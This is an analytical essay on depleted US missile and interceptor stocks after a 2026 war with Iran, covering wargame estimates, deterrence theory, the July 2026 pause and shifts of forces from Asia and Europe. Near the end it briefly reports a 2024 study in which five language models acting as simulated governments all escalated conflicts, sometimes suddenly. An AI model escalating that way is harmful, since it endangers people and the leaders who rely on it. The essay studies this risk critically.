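The Pentagon's own method is the Munitions Requirements Process. In outline, intelligence analysts estimate the enemy's forces, and regional commanders divide the resulting targets among the services. Each service works out, usually with computer simulations, how many weapons of each type it would need to destroy its share. It then adds weapons for training and for forces that would stay out of that war. The results are secret, so outsiders cannot check a stockpile against the official requirement.

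Fein (2026), in *Theater Missile Defense Inventory*, a Heritage Foundation report from August, makes a similar calculation in public for a war with China:

interceptors needed = Chinese missiles × interceptors per missile × 1.3

The 1.3 multiplier allows for confusion and imperfect information. The result is 19,370 Patriot PAC-3 MSE and 5,525 THAAD interceptors. Readers can reproduce the THAAD figure by assuming three interceptors for each of 550 intermediate-range missiles and two for each of 1,300 medium-range ones. That makes 4,250, and multiplying by 1.3 gives 5,525.

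These totals assume that China fires its whole arsenal at places the Americans defend. Fein therefore also works out a minimum under optimistic assumptions. Half of the Chinese missiles never need intercepting, crews fire fewer interceptors at each of the rest, which saves 21.8 per cent of the Patriots, and ships take over another 6.5 per cent of the work:

19,370 × 0.5 × 0.782 × 0.935 ≈ 7,080

The same steps reduce the minimum for THAAD to about 1,390 interceptors. Both minimums are about three times what CSIS estimates the United States held before the Iran war.

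The weakest input is the number of interceptors fired per missile. Fein relies on the first four days of the Iran war, when American and allied crews fired about 1,738 interceptors at 565 ballistic and 57 cruise missiles. That is 2.8 per missile, and the true ratio was lower if Gulf crews fired some of those interceptors at drones. Fein has only low to medium confidence in the Patriot figure, because public estimates of China's cruise missiles are poor. The range of 7,000 to 19,000 is too wide to set a purchase target, but even its low end is far above the stock.

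### The Taiwan wargame of 2023

CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) shaped the public debate. It reports on a war game that Mark Cancian designed with Matthew Cancian of the Naval War College and Eric Heginbotham of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They ran the game 24 times, each time starting with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Two or three players on each side moved ships, aircraft and troops in turns that represented three and a half days, and each game covered three to four weeks of war. Dice, tables and computer programs determined the results of combat. The designers based the odds partly on history, such as an audit of how often Tomahawks failed in the 1991 Gulf War.

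The United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most scenarios. American losses typically included two aircraft carriers and 15 to 25 cruisers and destroyers. US forces usually fired about 5,000 long-range missiles. The Maritime Executive reports that they fired an average of about 4,000 JASSMs, 450 Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs), 400 Harpoons (older anti-ship missiles) and 400 Tomahawks over three weeks.

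The LRASM is a version of the JASSM that can find and hit a ship. In every scenario, American players used up the world stock within the first few days, because they had to sink the ships carrying China's troops and Chinese air defences made it dangerous to come close. The designers expected the air force to own only about 100 LRASMs by 2026 and the navy about 350, although only air force bombers can launch them in large numbers. Once the LRASMs were gone, aircraft had to attack with shorter-range weapons, and more of them were shot down or had to turn back.

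JASSMs did not run low until the third or fourth week. But the designers had projected a stock of about 6,500, and CSIS now estimates that the United States had 4,400 when the Iran war began. The newer figure excludes missiles still on order, which may explain part of the gap.

### Studies of 2025 and 2026

*Chapter 6* (2026) covers munitions in TIDALWAVE, a Heritage Foundation study. According to *Heritage Unveils "TIDALWAVE"* (2026), the study uses an AI-enabled computer simulation to follow a war between the United States and China for more than six months. It also tracks fuel, ships, aircraft and the delivery of supplies, which most wargames treat more simply. In the simulation, heavy fighting starts on day 30, and LRASMs, SM-3s and SM-6s run out within the next five to ten days. Patriots and THAADs last for two or three Chinese salvos. The Daily Signal, a news site founded by Heritage,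 reports that key munitions would start running short after about a week and be gone after 35 to 40 days in most cases.

TIDALWAVE's most useful addition is what Heritage calls the launcher paradox. The missile shortage appears to ease later in the war because China has destroyed many of the aircraft and ships that would have fired the missiles. If 50 bombers each launch 16 missiles a day, they use 800 a day. If 40 of them are destroyed on the ground, the other ten use only 160, and the same stock lasts five times as long. A stock that lasts longer than expected can therefore be a sign of defeat. Buying more strike missiles would help little in that war unless the bombers survived to carry them.

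Heritage supports its timeline by citing agreement among several independent wargames, but some of that evidence is the CSIS game and work based on it, so the two studies do not separately confirm how fast missiles run out. Heritage also writes that Chinese attacks destroyed 90 per cent of allied aircraft on the ground in most CSIS scenarios. CSIS found that about 90 per cent of the aircraft lost were lost on the ground, which is a much smaller number.

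After the Iran war, Seth Jones of CSIS returned to the question in *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* He concludes from several wargames that US forces could use hundreds of LRASMs and thousands of JASSMs in the first week of such a war. If so, use would be heaviest at the start, as it was over Iran. Jones also finds that, years before the Iran campaign, the United States already lacked enough munitions for a long war with China.

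The munitions needed would depend on the kind of war. CSIS's *Report Launch* introduces a 2025 study for which Mark Cancian and his colleagues ran 26 games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The blockade begins with the Chinese coast guard and militia boats boarding and seizing merchant ships. The U.S. Navy would probably fire far fewer LRASMs in the first week if it were escorting convoys than if it were trying to sink an invasion fleet, but interceptors to protect the merchant ships could matter more.

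### How long the JASSMs would last

The JASSM is the best missile for a worked comparison because the Iran war used many of them and the 2023 game used more of them than any other type. Dividing 4,000 missiles by 21 days gives about 190 a day. CSIS's latest estimate is that the Iran war has used about a third of the 4,400, which leaves about 2,930:

2,930 / 190 ≈ 15 days

The prewar stock would have lasted 23 days at the game's rate, so the Iran war used up about a week's supply. The calculation assumes that every JASSM in the world is within reach of the Pacific bases, that enough bombers survive to launch them, that crews fire at a steady rate and that commanders keep none for another war. It also counts old and new JASSMs alike.

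| What changes | JASSMs available | Used per day | Days covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (basic calculation) | 2,930 | 190 | 15 |
| Stock as it was before the Iran war | 4,400 | 190 | 23 |
| Commanders keep a fifth for other wars | 2,340 | 190 | 12 |
| Only the extended-range version counts | 1,730 | 190 | 9 |
| Crews fire at half the game's rate | 2,930 | 95 | 31 |

The fourth row's count of 1,200 older JASSMs comes from *Conflict in the Western Pacific and the Defense Industrial Base*, a set of slides for Congress by Cancian, Cancian and colleagues. Players in the game avoided the older version because of its short range. US forces fired mainly the newer version at Iran, so the remaining missiles are, on average, less useful in the Pacific than the ones they fired.

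In the same slides, only 500 extended-range JASSMs are used in three weeks, apparently because the count includes only the missiles expected to be in the Pacific. At that rate the current stock would last four months. Anyone quoting a number of days should therefore say which version of the game it comes from.

New production would make almost no difference during such a war. Fortune (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin plans to build 396 extended-range JASSMs in 2026 and could build up to 860 a year, or fewer than three a day, if the line made nothing else.

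### What the Iran war used and what it left

All seven missile types that CSIS calls critical would be useful in the Pacific, but running out of some would hurt much sooner than running out of others. Interceptors matter most at the start, because China would probably open the war by attacking air bases in Japan and Guam. In the 2023 game, American players never called forward the army and marine missile units waiting in Hawaii, and gave the transport aircraft to Patriot battalions instead. Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* similarly calls the gap in defensive interceptors the most acute problem and an under-appreciated one.

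The drop in Tomahawk stocks is a less urgent problem than headlines suggest. According to the slides for Congress, ships mostly stayed out of range until the fourth week. If US forces fired 400 Tomahawks in three weeks, the 2,000 or so that remain would last more than three months, so the number used against Iran would matter mainly in a long war.

The war with Iran barely reduced US stocks of anti-ship weapons. CSIS lists the LRASM, the Naval Strike Missile and an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk among the munitions that US forces used little or not at all against Iran. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won’t undercut deterrence of China* (2026) counts anti-ship missiles, submarine torpedoes and JDAMs among the stocks that the United States still has. But the LRASM stock was already small before the war.

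Heritage estimates that the US has fewer than 450 LRASMs and, based on wargames held for Congress, needs 1,000 to 1,200. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it says fewer than 250 are operational. The 2025 budget included plans to buy 115. At that rate, going from 450 to the needed number would take between five and six and a half years. Torpedoes are in a better position. Heritage estimates a stock of 1,300 of the main American type and wartime use of 60 to 120 a week, so the stock would last about 11 to 22 weeks.

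The Iran war could still slow the growth of the LRASM stock, because Lockheed Martin builds LRASMs and JASSMs on the same production line. Any capacity it uses to replace JASSMs fired at Iran can't be used for LRASMs. In 2023 the CSIS designers recommended shifting production from JASSMs to LRASMs, because the two missiles are 70 per cent alike and that year's plans had what they called a "backward" balance of 581 JASSMs to 88 LRASMs.

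Taiwan's own anti-ship missiles are also scarce. In the CSIS games, Taiwan used them all within about a week. Jones estimates that the United States has yet to deliver about $32 billion of weapons it agreed to sell Taiwan, including Harpoons for coastal defence.

### China's missiles

China can also run short of munitions, but few assessments of American stocks count China's. In the 2023 game, China's best anti-ship missiles often ran out early. In some runs American ships could then approach Taiwan in the third or fourth week, although they remained in danger from Chinese aircraft and submarines.

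The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military estimated that the country had about 3,100 ballistic and ground-launched cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range, not counting missiles carried by aircraft and ships. The number of launchers limits how many China can fire at once. According to Fein, it has enough launchers for 28 per cent of its short-range ballistic missiles, 23 per cent of the medium-range ones and 55 per cent of the intermediate-range ones, which can reach Guam.

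Fein's figures imply that China has about 300 launchers for 550 intermediate-range missiles. One full salvo would leave 250 missiles, too few for a second full salvo. But at three interceptors per missile, stopping the first would take 900 THAAD interceptors, about twice the American stock before the Iran war. Chinese commanders might also hold some missiles back, because the main missile of this type can carry a nuclear warhead.

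The largest gap in what outsiders know is how many missiles China produces. Jones writes that China's defence industry is on a wartime footing but gives no monthly figure for missiles. Ukraine's daily counts of Russian launches help analysts check claims about Russian output, but no such record exists for China. An estimate that treats China's stock as fixed could be wrong, as the 2022 forecasts about Russia were, especially for a war lasting months.

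TIDALWAVE, a Heritage study, found that US forces would become unable to continue fighting in less than half the time that Chinese forces would, according to Fox News. The Trump administration sought redactions before publication, and outsiders cannot fully check the comparison.

### What a wargame can and cannot show

Wargames are useful for finding which assumptions matter. The CSIS designers changed one assumption at a time, such as whether Japan lets American aircraft fight from its bases or how well ships defend themselves. American aircraft losses ranged from 90 to 774 across the 24 runs, so no single figure is a sound forecast, but the LRASM result held under every change.

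The LRASM shortage would nearly disappear if the extended-range JASSM could also hit ships at sea. A squadron of 12 bombers could then carry about 200 stealthy anti-ship missiles, and under that assumption American strategy became "an almost uncomplicated exercise". The wargame's designers were unsure whether the missile would have this ability. A classified answer might be more useful to a congressional committee than another wargame.

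The share of runs the United States wins depends on which games the designers choose to play, so it is not the probability of winning a war. Suppose the United States wins 90 per cent of games in which Japan opens its bases and 10 per cent of those in which it refuses. It then wins 70 per cent overall if the designers let Japan agree in three-quarters of the games, but 30 per cent if Japan agrees in only a quarter. Neither figure measures how likely Japan is to agree. The 24 runs also share the same rules and starting stocks, so they are not 24 separate pieces of evidence.

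Classified games have reportedly gone worse for the United States than the CSIS games, and the CSIS designers suggest several reasons. Many classified games cover only the first few days, when American forces are weakest. Others are designed to find weaknesses in a plan, so the players face an enemy stronger than the most likely one. Before the 1991 Gulf War, models that assumed Iraq's army was as strong as it appeared predicted far more American casualties than the war caused.

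Every wargame about munitions also depends on its designers' assumptions about weapons that nobody has used in such a war. No country has fired an LRASM at a defended fleet. If only half as many missiles reach their targets as the designers assumed, the players need twice as many to score the same number of hits, and the stock runs out sooner.

### Who gains from alarm

Arms makers profit when Congress buys more missiles, and research institutes gain attention and sometimes money from a crisis they study. Ozan Ahmet Cetin, of the Turkish research institute SETA, argues in TRT World's *US running low on military stockpiles* that companies and think tanks can "absolutely amplify" the sense of crisis. Cetin accepts that some shortages are real but thinks self-interest leads some firms and their allies to present them as broader and deeper than public evidence supports.

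Reisener (2026) wrote in *Bare Shelves* that US forces fired around 800 Patriots on the first day of the Iran war. The article appeared in the magazine of the Navy League, which campaigns for a stronger navy. The figure is very hard to believe, because Fein counts 1,738 interceptors of all types fired by American and allied crews in four days. Fein also warns that reaching the goals in the report would take 29 to 86 years at current production rates. The 29-year estimate is for Patriot, and it falls to nine years if Lockheed Martin reaches its target of 2,000 a year. The report also proposes a tax credit or grants for missile makers.

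Funding is a limited guide to bias. CSIS lists large arms companies among its donors, but the Smith Richardson Foundation, a private charity, paid for *The First Battle of the Next War*. CSIS has also found that the United States has enough munitions to continue fighting Iran and plenty of cheap bombs, which does not help sellers of expensive missiles. Officials who deny a shortage have interests too, because they have to defend the war that used the missiles.

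Cancian replies that companies have been reluctant to expand production without long contracts. That is a fair point against the idea that industry invented the shortage, but companies that want long contracts before expanding also have good reason to stress how urgent the need is. The strongest evidence that the problem is real, such as the GAO's November audit, comes from bodies that sell nothing and do not depend on arms makers for money.

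## Judging what depletion does to deterrence and escalation

A shortage of missiles may change what a government and its rivals dare to do, even if the war the missiles were meant for never comes. Commentators have argued that low stocks made Trump hold back in July 2026, that they make attacking Taiwan more tempting to China, and that they put pressure on commanders to strike first. Deterrence theory can explain each of these effects, so a plausible explanation alone is weak evidence that the effect is real.

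### Denial, punishment and shifts in power

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attack look unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with losses whether or not the attack succeeds. In Snyder's scheme, an attacker considers how much it values the goal, how the defender might respond, what losses each response would cause, and how likely it is to win anyway.

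The missiles the United States has used up over Iran mainly serve deterrence by denial. Patriots keep air bases working, and long-range missiles can hit an invader's ports and airfields from a safe distance. The United States has lost less of its ability to punish, because it still has its bombs, its nuclear weapons and its power to impose blockades or sanctions.

The location of weapons matters as much as their number. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) argues that denial needs strong forces in or near the place a rival might attack, and that the rival must know about them. On that view, moving a Patriot battery from South Korea to Jordan weakens denial in Korea even though the American total stays the same. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) adds that denial forces are easy to display in exercises and can still fight if deterrence fails.

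A country that cannot rely on denial has to trust its ally's threats of punishment. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, writes that people in Cold War Japan saw little need to discuss such American threats, because Soviet conventional forces in the Far East were not much stronger than the alliance's. If the Pacific has fewer interceptors and missiles, Tokyo has to depend more on threats that Washington might hesitate to carry out.

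The effect of a shortage depends on how close the rival already was to attacking. Suppose the rival values a territory at 100 and expects to lose 50 by fighting for it, whether or not it wins. Attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. A defender's shortage that raises that chance from 20 to 35 per cent would not lead the rival to attack, but one that raises it from 45 to 60 per cent would.

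Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight when a deal could spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is that a declining state may not trust its opponent to honour a deal later. In the example, an attack with a 60 per cent chance of success is worth 60 − 50, or 10, to the rival. Once the defender has refilled its stocks and the chance is back at 45 per cent, an attack is worth −5 and the rival can no longer threaten one. The defender could secure peace today with concessions worth 10, but would have no reason to keep making them once it recovered. A rival that expects this may prefer to fight now.

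Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism lies behind preventive wars, attacks meant to strike first, and disputes over things that change future power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. The problem is most dangerous when power shifts quickly. American munitions stocks will take until about 2030 to recover, so a rival has less reason to hurry than if they recovered suddenly, but more time to prepare.

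Fearon's other main answer is that governments have private information about their own strength and good reason to misrepresent it. Missile stocks fit this explanation well because they are secret. Iran could learn little from Trump's claim in July that he had far more munitions than he needed, since he had reason to say so whether or not it was true.

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, which means making an opponent do something. The American bombing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz is compellence, and it works only if Iran expects the bombing to go on. If Iranian leaders think the Americans will soon run short of Patriots, they may hold out. Ari Cicurel of JINSA makes this argument in Jewish Insider's *As Iran war depletes U.S. missile stocks*, saying the shortage weakens American leverage against Iran now.

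Schelling also described how two sides that fear a surprise attack can each become more likely to launch one. A shortage of interceptors adds to that fear and gives a defender that may not survive the next salvo more reason to destroy the attacker's launchers first.

| What a shortage might lead to | Reason | Closest recent case |
|---|---|---|
| The short side holds back | Retaliation would do it more damage | American offensive shelved, July 2026 |
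| A rival attacks sooner | Its advantage will shrink as stocks recover | Russian missile attacks on Ukraine, summer 2026 |
| The short side tries to end the war | Each week uses up more of its reserve | Israel, June 2025 |
| The short side strikes launchers early | Each launcher destroyed saves interceptors | Proposed American offensive, July 2026 |
| The short side uses less precise weapons | The precise ones are gone | Russia, 2022–23 |
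| The short side threatens nuclear use | It has few other ways to do serious damage | Russia, autumn 2022 |

The July offensive appears twice because American commanders drew opposite conclusions from the same shortage.

The Israeli case shows how easily two events can look like cause and effect just because they happened close together. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Israel was running low on Arrow interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at very high altitude, and a ceasefire followed within a week. But by then Israel and the United States had bombed the main nuclear sites they had set out to hit, which was reason enough to stop.

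### What Russia did when it ran short

Russia is the best-documented case of a nuclear power that ran low on precision munitions during a war, and it turned to less precise weapons. In June 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence said Russia was firing Kh-22s, anti-ship missiles designed in the 1960s, at targets on land, probably because it was short of modern missiles. A Kh-22 can miss a target on land by hundreds of metres. On 14 January 2023 one hit an apartment block in Dnipro and killed 46 people.

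Russian doctrine also gave analysts a reason to expect nuclear threats. The military doctrine of 2000, when Russia had few precision weapons, allowed nuclear use in response to a large conventional attack in situations critical to national security. The 2010 version narrowed this to attacks that threatened the existence of the state. The 2014 version added the idea of non-nuclear deterrence, which relies partly on precision missiles. In a 2020 study of Russian military writing, Michael Kofman, Anya Fink and Jeffrey Edmonds of CNA, an American research institute, described a sequence in which conventional precision strikes come before nuclear ones. If so, a country that has run out of precision missiles may turn to nuclear weapons sooner.

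Events since 2022 fit that prediction poorly. President Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert on 27 February 2022, when his missile depots were still nearly full. Missiles were running short by the time he made his best-known threat, on 21 September 2022, but Ukraine had also just broken through Russian lines near Kharkiv. Russian missile production had recovered by November 2024, when he formally widened the conditions for nuclear use two days after news that Washington had allowed ATACMS strikes inside Russia. The threats followed defeats and Western decisions more closely than they followed changes in Russia's missile stocks.

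Russia dealt with the shortage by importing Shaheds and building more weapons. A war with NATO might leave it less time to do that, so the war in Ukraine doesn't rule out a link between missile shortage and nuclear risk in a larger war.

### A test for "shortage held them back"

Commentators often notice a low stock and a cautious decision and assume that one caused the other. The claim that a shortage constrained a decision is convincing only if:

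- leaders knew of the shortage when they decided;
- the option they rejected needed the scarce weapon;
- no other weapon or tactic could replace it at an acceptable cost;
- other explanations fit the decision less well.

Knowing that stocks are low does not necessarily restrain a leader. Trump went to war even though Caine had warned him that the United States did not have the stocks for a prolonged conflict, according to a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

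### The July 2026 pause

On 24 July Trump stopped the nightly bombing around the Strait of Hormuz and shelved a larger offensive, two decisions that many news reports treated as one. Central Command had planned 10 to 14 days of strikes on Iran's remaining missile launchers, command posts and naval forces, according to Alhurra's *Seventy-Eight Hours to Stand Down* (2026).

The end of the nightly bombing has a simple explanation unrelated to munitions. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reported that Admiral Cooper, who ran the campaign, advised stopping it because his forces had hit most of the targets on their list. He saw no point in continuing unless Trump returned to major combat and struck the 20 per cent of planned targets left over from the spring.

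A shortage could have blocked the larger offensive, and Trump had heard about the problem by the time he decided. Caine raised it at the meeting, and CBS News' *Rapid pace of interceptor and precision-guided weapons use worries Trump administration* (2026) had appeared the evening before.

How much Trump understood is less certain. According to the Post, he confronted Hegseth at Camp David a week later about why he had apparently been misled, saying he thought the munitions problem "had been fixed". The White House said the exchange never happened. If it did, Trump may not have grasped the scale of the shortage on 24 July, which would make the shortage a weaker explanation for that day's decision.

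The planned offensive needed scarce weapons mainly for defence. Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026) reports that US forces had been shifting to guided bombs and other short-range weapons for attack, partly because they were striking targets near the coast. But Iran would probably have answered a larger attack with more missiles, and Patriot interceptors have no substitute against ballistic missiles. Ynet's *Trump holds off major Iran escalation after Pentagon warns of interceptor shortage* (2026) reports that Iranian forces had already spent two weeks firing at American bases in Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

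Cooper thought there was a substitute of another kind. He argued that a big attack on the launchers would reduce Iran's fire and so save interceptors over time. Whether he was right depends on how much Iran could still fire. In the spring American crews probably used about 140 Patriots a day for the first four days and about 15 a day after the first week. If Iran could have repeated that, a 14-day offensive would have used roughly

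4 × 140 + 10 × 15 = 710

of the 800 or so Patriots left. If Iran could manage only a quarter as much fire, the total would have been about 180. Crews were using about 12 a day in July, so an offensive that silenced Iran completely would have repaid its cost in interceptors after 15 days in the milder case and after 59 in the worse one.

That comparison assumes that the July exchanges would otherwise have continued, but Iran stopped firing when the Americans did, an arrangement Axios called "quiet for quiet". Any offensive would have used more interceptors than a pause that held. Cooper's argument was reasonable if the choice was between two kinds of fighting, but Caine's warning was more persuasive once stopping was an option.

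Caine told Trump that the military could carry out the options successfully but warned of the consequences, as Al-Monitor's *US holds fire against Iran as reports emerge of stockpile concerns* (2026) reported. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that he saw the shortage as an added risk rather than something that would prevent the offensive, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials claim munitions shortage wouldn't hinder renewed Iran strikes* (2026). A shortage can still affect the decision, because a president who expects more American deaths for the same gain may reasonably refuse an attack that his generals could complete.

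The claim's main weakness is that several other explanations are strong. On the Friday of the decision, Omani officials arrived in Tehran to discuss reopening the strait, and two regional officials told CBS that the Americans had paused deliberately to protect those talks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump wants to give U.S.-Iran talks ‘some space’ as he weighs escalation* (2026) reports that Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations, also said Trump was giving the talks room and denied that munitions had played a part.

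Gulf governments were urging restraint because Iran could hit their oil plants. In May, Trump had held off on an attack partly because Gulf leaders had the same fear, according to Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026). Trump said he had been an hour away from giving the order, but American officials said he had not decided to strike.

Two events that seem to support this explanation came too late to have caused the July decision. Alhurra reported that Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman warned Trump on Saturday that Iran would probably retaliate against Gulf energy sites. The Houthis claimed attacks on Saudi oil facilities the same day. Both events may have helped keep the bombers on the ground afterwards, and oil markets were already under strain because the strait was closed.

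Few people in Trump's inner circle or at the Pentagon expected the offensive to achieve its aims without ground troops, according to Israel Hayom. Gulf News' *US General Caine warns Trump advisers airpower won't defeat Iran* (2026) cites an August CNN report that Caine himself thought air power alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's goals. These doubts would weigh against using Patriots on the offensive even if stocks were full.

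The public evidence suggests that the interceptor shortage was probably one reason Trump shelved the larger offensive, but nobody has shown that he would have gone ahead with full stocks. James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations went further in August, writing that the shortage had reportedly persuaded Trump to call off the attack. The officials who described Caine's warning may have wanted more money for munitions or an end to the war, while Trump and Waltz had reason to hide a weakness from Iran.

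The same dispute returned within days. On 3 August Trump said that he had ordered and then cancelled "the biggest attack since World War II". He credited advice from allies (Goff, 2026, *Did shortage of interceptor missiles stop US strike on Iran?*), while one of the Post's sources said that munitions shortages were part of the reason he held back.

The coming months will offer a better test of whether the shortage stopped Trump in July. He said in November that "we'll see what happens after January 1", according to The Delaware Dispatch, and the New York Times reported that he was considering extensive new strikes. The army receives about 27 Patriots a month, so by January it will have added fewer than 150 to the July stock even if crews fire none. If Trump orders a long offensive then, the shortage was probably not what stopped him in July, but if he waits, the evidence will remain as mixed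 as it is now.

### Weapons and ships taken from Asia and Europe

The effects outside the Middle East are easier to document, because allies and commanders have complained about them.

| Date | What happened | Where it reduced defences |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | The United States moved some air defence equipment to the Middle East | South Korea |
| By early August 2026 | The Pentagon moved stored weapons to refill its Middle East depots | Asia and Europe |
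| By late August 2026 | The navy sent its only dedicated Pacific aircraft carrier to the Middle East | Western Pacific |
| Autumn 2026 | Patriot deliveries ran at 12 a month, with about 60 more held up | Ukraine |

Air defences sent to another region take a long time to bring back. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Pacific, told senators in April 2025 that sending one Patriot battalion to the Middle East had taken 73 C-17 transport flights. In a Pacific crisis, C-17s would also have to carry troops and fuel.

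On 14 August a classified Pentagon document recorded objections from several senior officers to keeping forces in the Middle East for longer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Military leaders warn Hegseth against extending Iran war operations* (2026) reported that Paparo disagreed with sending more ships, including a carrier group. The heads of European and Southern Command and the navy's top admiral also objected, although all of them would carry out the order. The navy's top admiral said that barely a quarter of its destroyers were ready to deploy.

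Those objections were largely about ships, crews and maintenance. A rival who sees a weaker American position in the Pacific may be responding to the missing carrier as much as to the missing Patriots, and buying more missiles would not return the carrier to the region. Analysts who attribute all of the risk to munitions will overestimate how much a larger missile budget can reduce that risk.

Delays in deliveries to allies are harder to interpret. Japan's 400 Tomahawks were due between 2025 and early 2028, and the Pentagon may now delay some of them to refill its own stocks. That would reduce the number of missiles Tokyo could fire without asking Washington, though not the total number facing China, and it could make Japanese leaders doubt later promises. The IISS expects allies to face delivery shortfalls into the late 2020s, according to *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks,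 Straining Pacific Commitments*.

Taiwan's total backlog of American weapons, worth about $32 billion, is poor evidence of the Iran war's effects because Taiwan had already been waiting years for deliveries when the war began. The contract for its 400 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, for example, dates from 2023 and runs to March 2029. A delivery date that slipped after February 2026 would be much better evidence, particularly for Patriots, which American forces also need.

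Ukraine has suffered the clearest harm from depletion. The Post reported in August that the country was running out of air defences, with few Western stocks left to draw on.

### How rivals have behaved

Russia's behaviour in 2026 is the best evidence that a rival takes advantage of a shortage. It fired far more ballistic missiles at Ukraine in July than in April instead of saving them for the winter. Welsch's explanation that Moscow was exploiting the lack of Patriots is plausible. Production grew far too slowly to explain the rise, though missiles saved earlier in the year may account for some of it. But Russia was already at war with Ukraine, and choosing when to fire is a much smaller step than starting a war with a NATO member.

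Trump visited China in November 2026, and China had not attacked Taiwan by early December. This is almost no evidence that deterrence is intact, because peace would be very likely even if the shortage had doubled the risk of an attack. If the normal chance of an attack is 2 per cent a year, doubling it to 4 per cent would lower the chance of peace over nine months only from about 98.5 per cent to 97 per cent.

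Chinese military exercises are not much more informative, because Beijing held large ones around Taiwan every year from 2022 to 2025, before the war with Iran. William Burns, then the director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi Jinping had told the military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Readiness by that year would therefore not show that the shortage had tempted China. Analysts would learn more if China changed its plans after February 2026, for example by gathering invasion shipping earlier than planned.

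The same problem applies to North Korea. It launched more ballistic missiles in 2022, when American stocks were much fuller, than in any earlier year, so a test after the Americans moved equipment out of South Korea in March would not necessarily be a response to the move. It has also sent ballistic missiles to Russia, which suggests it does not expect to need all of them soon.

### The case that deterrence still holds

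CSIS's researchers, whose estimates started much of the alarm, do not think deterrence has collapsed. They see enough weapons left for the war with Iran, and in May they judged that stocks were still high enough to deter, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Analysis Finds Iran War Significantly Depleted Munition Storage* (2026). The summer's fighting has since used another 230 or so Patriots, so the judgement about deterrence is weaker now, but it is still reasonable for China because the Iran war used few anti-ship weapons.

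Supporters of the war can also argue that fighting demonstrates resolve. Brad Bowman of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says deterrence rests on rivals' perception of both American capability and political will. Firing more than 1,000 Tomahawks reduces American capability but may strengthen the perception of political will.

Researchers disagree about how much such a reputation matters. In a 2005 study of Cold War and pre-war crises, Daryl Press found that leaders judged an opponent's threats by its present power and interests, and paid little attention to its past behaviour. If he is right, China is deterred by the Tomahawks that remain rather than by those already fired. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that countries that backed down in one dispute were more likely to face another challenge, which suggests that past behaviour matters.

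Even on the second view, the lesson of this war is unclear. The United States attacked Iran twice in a year, which looks resolute, but then stopped several times before achieving its stated aims. Bowman himself fears China may conclude that it could "roll the dice in the Taiwan Strait". Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, called the shortage a "dangerous moment" for the same reason.

Some officials blame public reports of low stocks. Trump wrote on 3 September that such reports were "actually treasonous", according to *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (Scribner, 2026), and the White House has said that accurate published numbers would endanger national security. The complaint has some force, because rivals act on what they believe. A headline that most THAAD interceptors are gone could embolden a government that had assumed US stocks were full.

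China is probably not such a government. Chinese analysts can read the same Pentagon budget books that CSIS uses, and Beijing also has satellites and spies. It probably learns little about the missiles from the published estimates. It may learn more from the leaks about quarrels at Camp David and generals who object to orders, because such disputes bear on political will.

Silence would also do harm, because Congress decides whether to pay for replacements, and voters and legislators cannot judge a request for tens of billions of dollars if officials deny the shortage it is meant to fix. If the Post's account of Camp David is right, even the president had not known how bad the problem was. As a compromise, officials could publish less about current stocks and more about contracts and delivery dates, which show rivals that the shortage will end.

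### Faster targeting and the time to decide

Critics of AI targeting systems fear that they shorten the time leaders have to think before a war widens. For a single target the relationship is

time to decide = warning time − time for staff work

Suppose an Iranian crew takes 30 minutes to drive a launcher out of a tunnel and fire it, and the staff need 25 minutes to confirm the target and assign an aircraft. The commander has five minutes to decide. If AI software cuts the staff work to five minutes, the commander has 25 minutes to think.

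The benefit can easily disappear if a busy headquarters uses the saved minutes to approve more targets, or if the enemy adapts. Analysts cited by Israel Hayom say Iran's Kheibar Shekan missile can stay fuelled and go quickly onto a mobile launcher, which shortens the warning. If its crew needs only ten minutes to launch, the software leaves the commander five minutes to decide, and without it the commander could not strike in time.

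Faster targeting can therefore give a commander the new option of striking first. A commander short of interceptors has more reason to use it, because destroying launchers on the ground saves Patriots. The enemy also has reason to fire early if it expects to lose its launchers within minutes. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and data processing were making nuclear missiles on mobile launchers easier to find, which weakens a country's confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike. The danger is greater with China or North Korea than with Iran, because China and North Korea have mobile missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, and they might mistake an attack on their conventional missiles for an attempt to destroy the nuclear ones.

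Simulations give some support to the worry. In a 2020 RAND Corporation wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries, and all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Those models are long out of date and were acting as heads of government, which Maven does not do. RAND's result is closer to the real problem, but a single game with invented forces can show only that such escalation is possible.

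The largest decisions of the Iran war have not been rushed in this way. According to Alhurra, officials and allies argued for 78 hours before Trump shelved the July offensive. Cooper had sent his advice earlier that week. Caine, Vice President JD Vance and the Gulf governments still objected, even though software found targets in seconds.

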